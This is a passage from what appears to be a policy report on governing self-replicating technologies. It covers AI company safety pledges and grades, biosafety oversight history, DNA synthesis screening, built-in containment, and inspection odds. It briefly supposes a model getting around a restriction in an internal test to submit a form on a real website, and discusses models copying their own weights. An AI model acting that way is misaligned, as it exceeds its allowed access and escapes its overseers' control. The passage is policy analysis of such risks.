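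High scores can also be misleading. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and so satisfied the commitment automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse harder to detect. For the rule against uncontrolled replication, the most relevant indicator is whether a company had tested for every danger on the White House's list, which includes self-copying. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of such testing.

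The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already suited the commitments. If so, selection worked in the opposite direction from Responsible Care, where the dirtier firms joined. In both cases, we can learn little about what the promise achieved by simply comparing members, because nobody knows what the same companies would have done without it.

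### Grades from outside

A public ranking can at least penalize companies that withhold information. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, hopes that public grades will create reputational pressure on companies that competition might otherwise push to put profit before safety. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. The indicators fall into six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and one indicator covers tests for dangerous abilities, including autonomous replication. Each expert graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged these grades for each area, then averaged the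 six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Disclosure may have raised their grades directly, or careful companies may be more willing to answer. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. It also cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It did not grade their spending on securing model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

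Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Stricter or more lenient graders would probably have moved all the grades together, so the ranking seems more reliable than the letter grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about ordinary business use, but it is less reassuring about self-copying, because a developer cannot recall weights that anyone can download.

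There is little evidence yet that the pressure works. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and most of the companies now answer it, whereas few showed interest at first. But xAI stopped answering this time. Of the eight companies that also appeared in the previous edition, four received a lower grade and only one, Meta, a higher one. The experts marked down the leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause, which suggests that these companies preferred a lower grade to keeping them. The grades are only roughly comparable between editions, because the institute had added two indicators and a new grader. The companies might also have slipped further without the Index.

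### What a developer has not noticed

Even an honest company can report only the incidents it knows about. If it detects a fraction d of its incidents and publishes a fraction r of those, the public hears about a fraction d × r of the total. For example, a company that detects 30% of its incidents and publishes all of those still leaves 70% unreported. Pledges, league tables and fear of bad publicity mostly affect r.

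Public reporting can also make the more careful company look worse. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and publishes all 16 that it detects. Another has 40 incidents, detects 20% and publishes all eight. A reader who counts the reports would conclude that the second developer is twice as safe, when it had twice as many incidents. Punishing companies for the incidents they disclose would make this problem worse by giving them a reason not to look for incidents.

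Late detection causes a similar problem. Suppose a model gets around a restriction during an internal test and submits a form on a real website. Staff check the test result but not the full log, and they discover the incident only two months later. If the company had said in the meantime that no such incident had occurred, it would have been sincere but wrong. The delay would matter far more if a model had copied its weights to an outside computer, because the copy could have made more copies before anyone at the company knew about it.

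## Funders, journals and professional standing: the record of biosafety

A safety report has more effect when someone who reads it controls the author's funding or career. Academic scientists depend on public agencies to fund their experiments, universities to employ them, and journals to publish their results. Each of these institutions can require scientists to follow a guideline as a condition of its support, usually without a new law, because nobody has a right to a grant or to publication in a journal.

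The effect of losing a grant depends on how much of a laboratory's budget comes from the funder that gave it. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year and could gain $300,000 from a forbidden experiment. There is a one-in-five chance that a funder will find out and stop funding the laboratory for three years. If that funder supplies 80% of the budget, the expected loss is $480,000, which is more than the laboratory would gain, but if it supplies 10%, the expected loss is only $60,000.

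Journals can refuse to publish experiments that broke safety rules. Scientists have to describe an experiment to get credit for it, so violators supply the evidence themselves, and a refusal denies them much of that credit. But the refusal comes only after the experiment, and it does little to deter someone who wants a product or a weapon.

### The recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to combine DNA from a tumour virus with *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared the result might be an infectious cancer, and Berg agreed to wait. In July 1974 he and ten other prominent researchers published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

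Reynolds writes that scientists "generally observed" the pause. Nobody monitored it, and the letter set no penalty for breaking it. However, few laboratories had mastered the technique, some of its inventors had signed the letter, and the delay lasted only about seven months.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to hold off on the most dangerous ones for the time being. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to lift the pause without such rules. One evening several lawyers explained that a laboratory whose organisms made people ill could face ruinous lawsuits, and this seems to have made the scientists more eager to agree.

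The NIH paid for much of this research in the United States, and in June 1976 it turned the Asilomar principles into its Guidelines. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to a sealed laboratory. Institutions that wanted NIH money had to set up oversight committees, now called institutional biosafety committees.

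Following the Guidelines is still a condition of NIH awards (NIH 2026). Each institution must register its committee, update the membership every year, and report significant problems, violations and accidents within 30 days. It must report some exposures to dangerous germs immediately. After a violation, the NIH can withdraw money from the project and from other recombinant DNA work at the same institution, so colleagues and administrators have a reason to watch each other.

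The NIH relaxed the rules repeatedly as experience showed that the early fears were exaggerated. This probably helped compliance, since scientists had less reason to evade the looser rules.

### Did private laboratories comply voluntarily?

The NIH could enforce its rules by withdrawing grants, but not against companies that had no NIH grants. Still, according to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, the rules were so well accepted that privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review voluntarily. Reynolds makes a similar claim about companies, but he took part in the workshop that produced the Foresight text, so his account is hardly independent confirmation.

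Companies did submit plans, and in 1980 the NIH set up a formal procedure for them. But they had reasons besides goodwill. Reynolds himself mentions that standard licensing agreements required compliance with the Guidelines. Stanford University required it of anyone using its basic patents on gene splicing. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, and Congress was considering several bills that would have done the same nationally. A company that ignored the NIH might have lost a licence or helped one of those bills to pass.

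Neither Reynolds nor the Foresight Institute gives the share of companies that took part, and only companies that asked for review left a record. The claim therefore shows that some companies volunteered, but not that most did.

Even scientists who depended on the NIH did not always comply with its rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the resulting material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of it only that September, from an article in *Science*. The experiment was probably harmless, but it shows how competition can tempt researchers to proceed before they have approval.

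Reporting was much worse in gene therapy, which the Guidelines also covered. After Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a trial in September 1999, the NIH looked for other serious medical problems in trials that used the same type of virus. It found 691. Researchers had reported only 39 of these (about 6%) to the NIH as promptly as its rules required. Many researchers had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose approval they needed by law. Some of the problems had nothing to do with the treatment, but the NIH could not judge which ones without the reports.

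The quality of the committees is harder to measure. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, asked several hundred of them for their minutes. Many sent nothing, and some of the minutes it received recorded hardly any discussion. The group was campaigning against biological weapons research, and sparse minutes do not prove that a committee's review was poor. But the group later found a serious case at Texas A&M University, where a worker caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in February 2006 while cleaning a chamber for airborne germs. The university did not report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as federal law required, until the Sunshine Project pressed it for records more than a year later. The CDC stopped the university's work on the most dangerous germs, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

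Outsiders can now check committees more easily. The NIH has published the membership of all active committees since June 2025 and expects institutions to post the committees' minutes online, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of policy changes.

### Martin Cline and He Jiankui

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat an inherited anaemia by adding working genes to patients' bone marrow. He applied to UCLA's committee on human experiments in 1979. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated one patient in Jerusalem and another in Naples. The committee refused permission days later. The Jerusalem hospital had approved a version of the treatment without recombinant DNA, but Cline used recombinant DNA.

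Rumours reached the NIH by September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. Colleagues and a reporter exposed the breach within about three months, after both patients had received the treatment. Cline stepped down as a division head but remained a professor. The NIH ended two of his grants and required advance approval for related work. For three years it also attached its findings to his new applications so every reviewer would see them.

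The treatment apparently neither helped nor harmed the patients. The first approved gene therapy began in the United States in 1990. The penalties may have encouraged others to wait for approval, though the early methods also worked too poorly to be very tempting.

The NIH had no such hold over He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who edited human embryos to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in autumn 2018, and a third child the following year. He Jiankui was on unpaid leave from his university, which denied knowing about the work, and a court later found that the team had forged its ethics approval. He also had his own companies and said he had paid for part of the work himself.

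*MIT Technology Review* exposed the project on 25 November 2018, after its reporter found an entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The twins had already been born. Several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy for months, and some had objected privately, but none stopped it. Reynolds expected every colleague to act as a kind of regulator, but some colleagues noticed the misconduct and did not tell anyone who could act on it.

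The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019, and no scientific journal published the study. In December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. He was charged with illegal medical practice because China's existing rules on embryo research had no clear penalties. In 2021 China changed its criminal law to make implanting edited embryos a specific offence. He Jiankui was free by April 2022 and soon announced new research.

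A Russian biologist who had announced similar plans in 2019 did not carry them out after health officials objected, so the scandal may have discouraged imitation. But the three children may pass the edited genes to their descendants, and punishing He Jiankui cannot reverse that. His need for credit did not prevent the violation either, since he had prepared videos and planned to present the work at a conference, apparently expecting admiration.

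### Promises and withheld grants

Scientists and governments have also stopped whole lines of research for a time.

| Pause | Research it covered | What held it together | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 to February 1975 | Two kinds of gene splicing | A request from leading researchers | The Asilomar meeting agreed on precautions |
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals | A promise by 39 flu researchers | The researchers declared it over |
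| October 2014 to December 2017 | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The US government withheld grants | The government adopted a review procedure |
| From May 2025 | Federally funded work that makes germs more dangerous | The US government suspended grants | Still in force at the NIH in late November 2026 |

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details, and the journals held back the papers. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days.

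The researchers kept to the pause for a year. The field was small, most of its leaders had signed, and anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble publishing. Many also depended on US grants. But both papers came out by June 2012, after the board had reversed its advice, so the two teams received full credit for the work that had caused the alarm. The researchers themselves decided when the pause had served its purpose, though those with US funding still had to wait for new federal rules.

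The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents at US government laboratories, including the possible exposure of dozens of CDC staff to anthrax. The government stopped new funding and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The NIH halted about 20 projects and later exempted roughly half of them. The pause lasted more than three years, and no laboratory could end it on its own. It did not apply to work that companies or foreign governments paid for.

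The exemptions also created disputes. The NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, continue a study of bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan, on condition that it stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. In January 2025, more than five years after the experiment, the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

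### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which alters a germ in ways that make it more harmful. An earlier policy was due to take effect the next day, and universities had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy.

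In June 2025, well before the new rules arrived, the NIH announced that it would terminate or suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects, according to the University of Maine's notice to its researchers, *New NIH "Dangerous Gain-of-Function" Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025). The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the September deadline for the new policy passed with nothing published, and saw signs that the NIH was still paying for risky virus research. The policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

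The policy bars federal money for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist drugs, and recreating an extinct one. The first outcome, making a biological agent more harmful, expressly includes creating mirror organisms. The United States has thus refused to fund mirror bacteria, as many scientists had urged, but the refusal covers only federal money.

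Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal falls under the rules. If it might, their institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single national panel then advises the funder. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say a project raises no concern. A researcher who unexpectedly produces a forbidden result must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours.

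A violation can cost up to five years of federal life sciences funding, and agencies may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. For a university that receives $400 million a year, the maximum loss would be $2 billion. Its administrators therefore have much more reason than a researcher with a single grant to check the paperwork, and they also have a reason to forbid anything that looks doubtful.

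Many scientists think the policy goes too far or is too vague. According to Huxiu's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the 2025 order had led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight of such work, thought the wording could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected it to discourage infectious disease research in general. An officer of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

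These critics have a stake in continued research funding, but the tuberculosis projects support their complaint. The definition depends on what experts consider a "non-trivial likelihood" of harm, and two honest committees could easily disagree about that.

A funder can apparently stop research quickly, even before it can specify what it wants to forbid. Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy, although another passage in the policy allows them 180 days, which would be mid-January. In late November Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for guidance. The NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had stated that the suspended projects would remain paused until the agency set its own requirements. By then, some laboratories had been waiting for well over a year.

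### Laboratories without grants

Howell (2026), in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity*, estimates that about a quarter of US research on disease-causing organisms takes place in the private sector. The 2026 policy covers some privately funded work indirectly, by requiring universities that accept federal life sciences money to look for dangerous experiments funded by others and report them every year. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, although refusing could count against it if it later applied for a grant or contract. The policy leaves further control of private research to future laws or regulations.

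The warehouse laboratory in Reedley, California, shows how much an operator outside this system can do unnoticed. In December 2022 a city code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, saw a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty building, a building code violation. *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* (2023), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, recounts that she went in and found laboratory equipment and thousands of vials, some labelled in a code nobody ever deciphered. The building also held a freezer labelled "Ebola", and CDC investigators identified at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis.

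A court-ordered inspection had revealed much the same thing months earlier. *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California, describes a lawsuit by a customer of the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, whose company sold faulty COVID tests. In mid-2022 the customer obtained the inspection of the company's Fresno site, which revealed germs and toxins in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

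According to the Office of Rep. Jim Costa, the city cleared the building under an old local ordinance, without federal money, and then had to fight a $30 million lawsuit over the materials it had destroyed. The House committee complained that it could not assess the danger because the CDC had refused to test unlabelled samples, as Han reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The CDC told Newsweek that it "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism.

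In spring 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, which concerned fraud, faulty medical devices and lying to the FDA. None was for keeping dangerous germs. Howell explains that the only federal biosafety law with enforceable penalties covers a list of the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax. HIV and tuberculosis are not on the list. Zhu's lawyers asked for a new trial. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives the new sentencing date as 14 December 2026, almost four years after Harper found the building.

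Accounts of the case often make it sound more sinister than the evidence supports. Federal agencies concluded that the germs were left over from a failed attempt to make the tests and posed no risk to humans. Howell suggests that the laboratory might have served a Chinese weapons effort but concedes that Zhu may simply be an opportunistic criminal. The case is still worrying as evidence about detection, because a careful operator with a tidy building might have escaped notice altogether. Early in 2026, more than two years after Zhu's arrest, investigators found refrigerators of vials in a Las Vegas house he owned, and many samples had decayed too far to identify.

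In August 2026 the NIH proposed to replace its Guidelines with a broader policy. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover every relevant project at an institution that receives any NIH money, whoever pays for the project. The agency also asked how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it doesn't fund, so it evidently still considered that problem unsolved fifty years after the first Guidelines.

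### Why grants and reputations mattered

The 1974 pause is the best evidence that a shared belief can be enough to make people follow a voluntary rule for a while. Scientists gave up exciting experiments with no threat of punishment, because people they respected had persuaded them that the danger might be real. They also expected to resume soon. Belief was weaker in the gene therapy trials, where many researchers thought reporting to the NIH merely duplicated their reports to the FDA, and compliance was dismal. The NIH could have withdrawn their grants, but this threat had little effect because nobody was looking for violations.

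The need to publish helped to expose He Jiankui, and it gave *Science* and *Nature* some control over the flu researchers. It had no effect in Reedley, where Zhu wanted customers and had reason to avoid attention. Commercial AI developers are closer to Zhu's position in this one respect, because they can earn money from a model without publishing how it works. Their investors and customers have not usually made following safety rules a condition of payment.

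The number of funders matters for the same reason as the number of laboratories. If each of three possible funders has a 5% chance of paying for a forbidden project, the chance that at least one will is about 14%, and with twenty funders it is about 64%. Mirror bacteria are a fairly favorable case by this measure, because most of the people who could make them want grants and publications. But one very rich donor could pay for the work without asking the NIH.

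## Controls on suppliers and built-in limits on replication

Even a laboratory with a rich private donor has to buy materials. If only a few companies sell an essential one, they can check every buyer. Watching 100 suppliers is much easier than watching the 10,000 laboratories they serve. Designing the replicator to stop working outside the laboratory would also reduce reliance on surveillance.

### How DNA suppliers screen orders

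Supplier control is best developed for made-to-order DNA. A biologist orders a gene by sending its sequence to a company, which builds the molecule chemically and mails it. In 2002 researchers announced that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount that private groups responded to the danger by writing screening software, which suppliers could use voluntarily by the mid-2000s.

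The software compares each order with sequences from dangerous germs and toxins. Suppliers also check the customer. In its explanation of the 2024 US rules, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told them to confirm that the buyer belonged to a legitimate institution, had a legitimate need for the DNA and raised no red flags. A match alone does not show that an order is illegitimate, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

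In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a common screening protocol. Members include Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies in the United States, and GenScript, which has large operations in China. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but that figure is old and hard to check, and many small companies could share the other 20%. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set a 2030 target of having more than 80% of all suppliers, including makers of DNA-printing machines, screen both orders and customers. Tests have also found gaps in the screening, and Monrad and colleagues warn that advances in AI may make many current methods inadequate unless suppliers update them.

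### Who pays for screening

Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and an expert spends an hour reviewing each flagged order at a cost of $100. The reviews cost $100,000 a year, and some honest customers will go to a faster rival. A rival that doesn't screen saves all this money. If it unknowingly helps someone start an epidemic, other people bear nearly all the harm.

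*Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such figure depends heavily on a guess about how likely a deliberate epidemic is. Even if the figure is right, most of the benefit goes to the public rather than to the supplier that pays for the screening.

This helps to explain why some companies have asked for a law that also binds their competitors. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the US think tank FAI, describes an open letter asking for such a law, signed by leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Large suppliers may also like rules that burden smaller rivals. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture,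 in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage, as a risk. Franz and colleagues reply that free screening software has made compliance much cheaper, which should help small firms most.

### The rules in late 2026

RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding, and mandatory regulation. In late 2026 Britain had voluntary guidance, the United States attached conditions to its funding, and the European Commission had proposed mandatory regulation.

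The White House issued its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

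CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 rules relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. This removes the main weakness of self-assessment, provided the institute gets the funding to run the tests.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories. A supplier that sells both to them and to laboratories the policy covers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI points out that one with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every company selling to US customers to screen orders, with audits and tests that imitate an attacker. In mid-November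 NTI was still urging Congress to combine this kind of proposal into one law. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that without audits or consequences, such a law would in effect be voluntary.

The UK government published its voluntary guidance in October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that by August 2026 ministers were considering a legal requirement to check customers. The European Commission wants common rules partly because national ones differ or do not exist. Its proposed Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and benchtop DNA machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Arthur Cox's *Bridging the Gap* notes that the proposal was still awaiting translation and formal scrutiny in mid-2026.

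Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American customers. This would not reach a foreign supplier that sells only in its own country. Groups of governments also coordinate export controls on some germs and equipment.

### Uranium and carbon

Jacobstein's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that supplier control would work badly for molecular machines. Nuclear weapons need scarce fissile uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but molecular machines could be built from carbon, which is too common to guard.

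Replication makes supplier controls less effective. Ten bombs need about ten times as much fissile material as one, so a government can limit the number of bombs by restricting the supply. But the builder of a replicator that uses common materials needs a supplier only for the first machine. That machine can then copy itself, so supplier controls can't limit the number of copies.

But Jacobstein's argument applies to a mature technology. The first molecular machines would presumably need rare instruments and skills, so control might work for some years and then fade as the tools became cheap. Control over DNA synthesis may be fading in the same way. Bacteria grow on sugar and salts, which are as hard to control as carbon, but the ability to make long, accurate DNA is scarce. Benchtop machines could spread that ability to thousands of laboratories. The US policy therefore requires such a machine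 to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Monrad and colleagues know of nobody who works full time on securing these machines.

Supplier controls suit mirror bacteria better for now. A mirror genome could have the same sequence as a harmless strain of *E. coli*, so the danger would lie in the handedness of the molecules. But a supplier would be very unlikely to make mirror DNA by accident, because making it requires mirror building blocks that few companies seem to sell. Those companies could report unusually large orders, though such orders would become common if mirror drugs became a big business.

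For AI the scarce input is advanced chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer of them than training it did.

### Machines that need a signal or a vitamin

A designer can also build a replicator that depends on a fuel or component it cannot make and that does not exist in the natural environment. Under this approach, called the vitamin architecture, the replicator cannot finish a copy unless it is supplied with the missing substance, even if it is surrounded by carbon.

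The broadcast architecture instead withholds information from the machine, which carries the tools to build a copy but no instructions. A transmitter sends the steps one at a time, such as picking up a part, turning it and attaching it, and every machine in range carries them out. A machine that drifts out of range stops because it has no next step, and switching off the transmitter stops them all for the same reason. Jacobstein wanted developers to encrypt the signal because otherwise anyone with a transmitter could take over the machines.

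Freitas and Merkle thought these two designs would remove "almost any possibility" of replication outside a highly artificial setting. For machines that do carry their own blueprint, they describe a safeguard against mutation from the Guidelines, which is to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error turns all of it into nonsense. The faulty machine could then build nothing. A bacterium with one wrong letter in its DNA, by contrast, usually survives, and very occasionally it no longer needs its special nutrient. Encryption would keep machines from gradually evolving past their built-in limits through such errors.

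Jacobstein concluded that molecular machines could be considerably safer than natural bacteria, which evolve quickly and use living things as food. This is a reasonable claim about design, but nobody has built such a machine, so the only measured failure rates come from biology.

### Bacteria that cannot live outside

For some experiments, the 1976 NIH Guidelines required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Fewer than one cell in 100 million were supposed to perpetuate the inserted DNA under conditions meant to imitate nature. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, built a strain of *E. coli* to meet this standard and named it χ1776 for the American bicentennial. It could not make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so it burst as it grew unless it was supplied with the compound. It also tolerated bile poorly, which made it hard for the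 strain to survive in the human gut.

At a survival rate of one in 100 million, up to 10,000 of the about one trillion bacteria in a litre of dense culture could survive. Diaminopimelic acid also occurs in nature, since many other bacteria make it. The strain was also slow and awkward to grow, and laboratories largely gave it up once the NIH relaxed its rules.

In 2015 two teams reported much stronger containment in *Nature*. George Church led one at Harvard, and Farren Isaacs, who later helped to write the argument for clear stopping points in mirror research, led the other at Yale. They altered *E. coli* so that several of its essential proteins would work only if they contained a synthetic amino acid. A cell may escape one such dependence through a single lucky mutation, but it would need several to escape them all. If one cell in a million can overcome each of two dependences, and the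 mutations are independent, only one in a trillion overcomes both:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹²

Neither team found any survivors in its best strains, using tests that could detect about one in 100 billion. That is at least 1,000 times better than the 1976 standard.

Over a longer time, the bacteria might still evolve to survive without the synthetic amino acid. In 2021 Aditya Kunjapur and colleagues reported growing three populations of a similar strain for 100 days while gradually reducing the supply of the amino acid, which favoured mutants that needed less of it. By the end the bacteria grew normally on a tenth of the original amount, but none could live without it.

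Finding no survivors does not prove that the escape rate is zero. If each cell escapes with probability r, the chance that none of N cells escapes is (1 − r)^N. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/N, so a clean test shows with 95% confidence only that

r < 3/N

If a test of a trillion cells finds no escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as three in a trillion. An industrial tank of 100,000 litres, at the same density as before, would hold 100,000 trillion cells. Even at a rate of one in a trillion, about 100,000 of them could escape.

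### Testing the organism

Inspectors can test built-in limits. To check a dependent strain, an inspector can put a sample on a medium without the nutrient and count what grows. By the formula above, checking the 1976 standard takes 300 million cells, which is less than a millilitre of dense culture. Checking a rate of one in a trillion takes about three litres. The test exposes few secrets because the inspector does not need to read the laboratory's notebooks. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, inspectors would have to judge why a laboratory keeps a germ, and two honest experts may disagree.

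The Foresight design rules would have helped in a similar way with machines. Besides the safeguards already described, they called for termination dates and for replication systems that generate audit trails, which could show an inspector how many copies a system had made.

A test of this kind covers only the sample, so a laboratory could submit its safe strain and keep a different one. Conditions in soil and guts also differ from those in a laboratory dish, and another organism there might supply what the strain lacks. The synthetic amino acids used in 2015 reduce this second risk because no known organism makes them.

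### Leaving the safeguard out

Built-in limits are most useful against accidents. In the earlier example of 200 laboratories, mistakes accounted for four-fifths of the risk. A penalty that stopped every deliberate violation lowered the yearly chance of at least one violation only from 87% to 80%. Built-in limits that made every mistake harmless would lower the yearly chance of at least one dangerous violation to about 33%.

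The remaining 33% comes from people who leave the safeguard out or remove it. Jacobstein conceded that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most built-in controls. Adamala and colleagues rejected nutrient dependence for mirror bacteria partly for this reason. A laboratory may also drop a safeguard because it slows the strain's growth and a rival is ahead.

AI models have no equivalent of a missing nutrient. Copied weights can run on any suitable computer, and companies all over the world rent these out. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and send customers only the answers. This works rather like a broadcast design, because the customer's software is useless without the connection. The developer can also encrypt the stored weights, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who copies the decrypted weights has a complete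 model that no longer depends on the developer. Training a model to refuse to copy itself gives little extra protection after a theft, since the thief can retrain it.

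## Inspections and informants

A laboratory that leaves the safeguard out of its replicators is unlikely to report this, so outsiders have to learn of the omission through an inspection or from someone who works there. Governments have decades of experience with inspections, mostly under treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

### From declaration to finding

An inspection regime normally starts with declarations, in which each party lists its relevant sites and what they contain. Inspectors then visit some of the sites, where they read records and take samples to check the declarations. Suppose a laboratory has declared a strain of bacteria that needs an artificial nutrient, but a few cells in the sample grow without it. This is an anomaly, a result that does not fit the declaration. A mutation or a contaminated dish could explain it, so the inspectors ask questions and test again before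 they accuse anyone.

If the suspected site is not on the list, another party may be able to demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The inspectors then report their findings, and the parties decide how to respond. The Chemical Weapons Convention follows much the same sequence. A study guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025) lists regular review of declarations, routine inspection of declared sites, challenge inspections on request, and investigations of alleged use.

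### The chance of finding a violation

If inspectors choose n of N sites at random, each site has a chance of n/N of receiving a visit. When d of the sites are violating the rule, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^d

With 200 laboratories and 20 random visits a year, the chance of visiting at least one violator in a year is 10% if there is one violator and 41% if there are five. If inspectors recognise the violation on only half of their visits to violators, the chances of discovery fall to 5% and 23%.

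The longer a violation continues, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they make a new random draw each year, a single violator who carries on for ten years has about a 40% chance of being caught. Someone who needs only six months to grow a mirror bacterium runs a much smaller risk.

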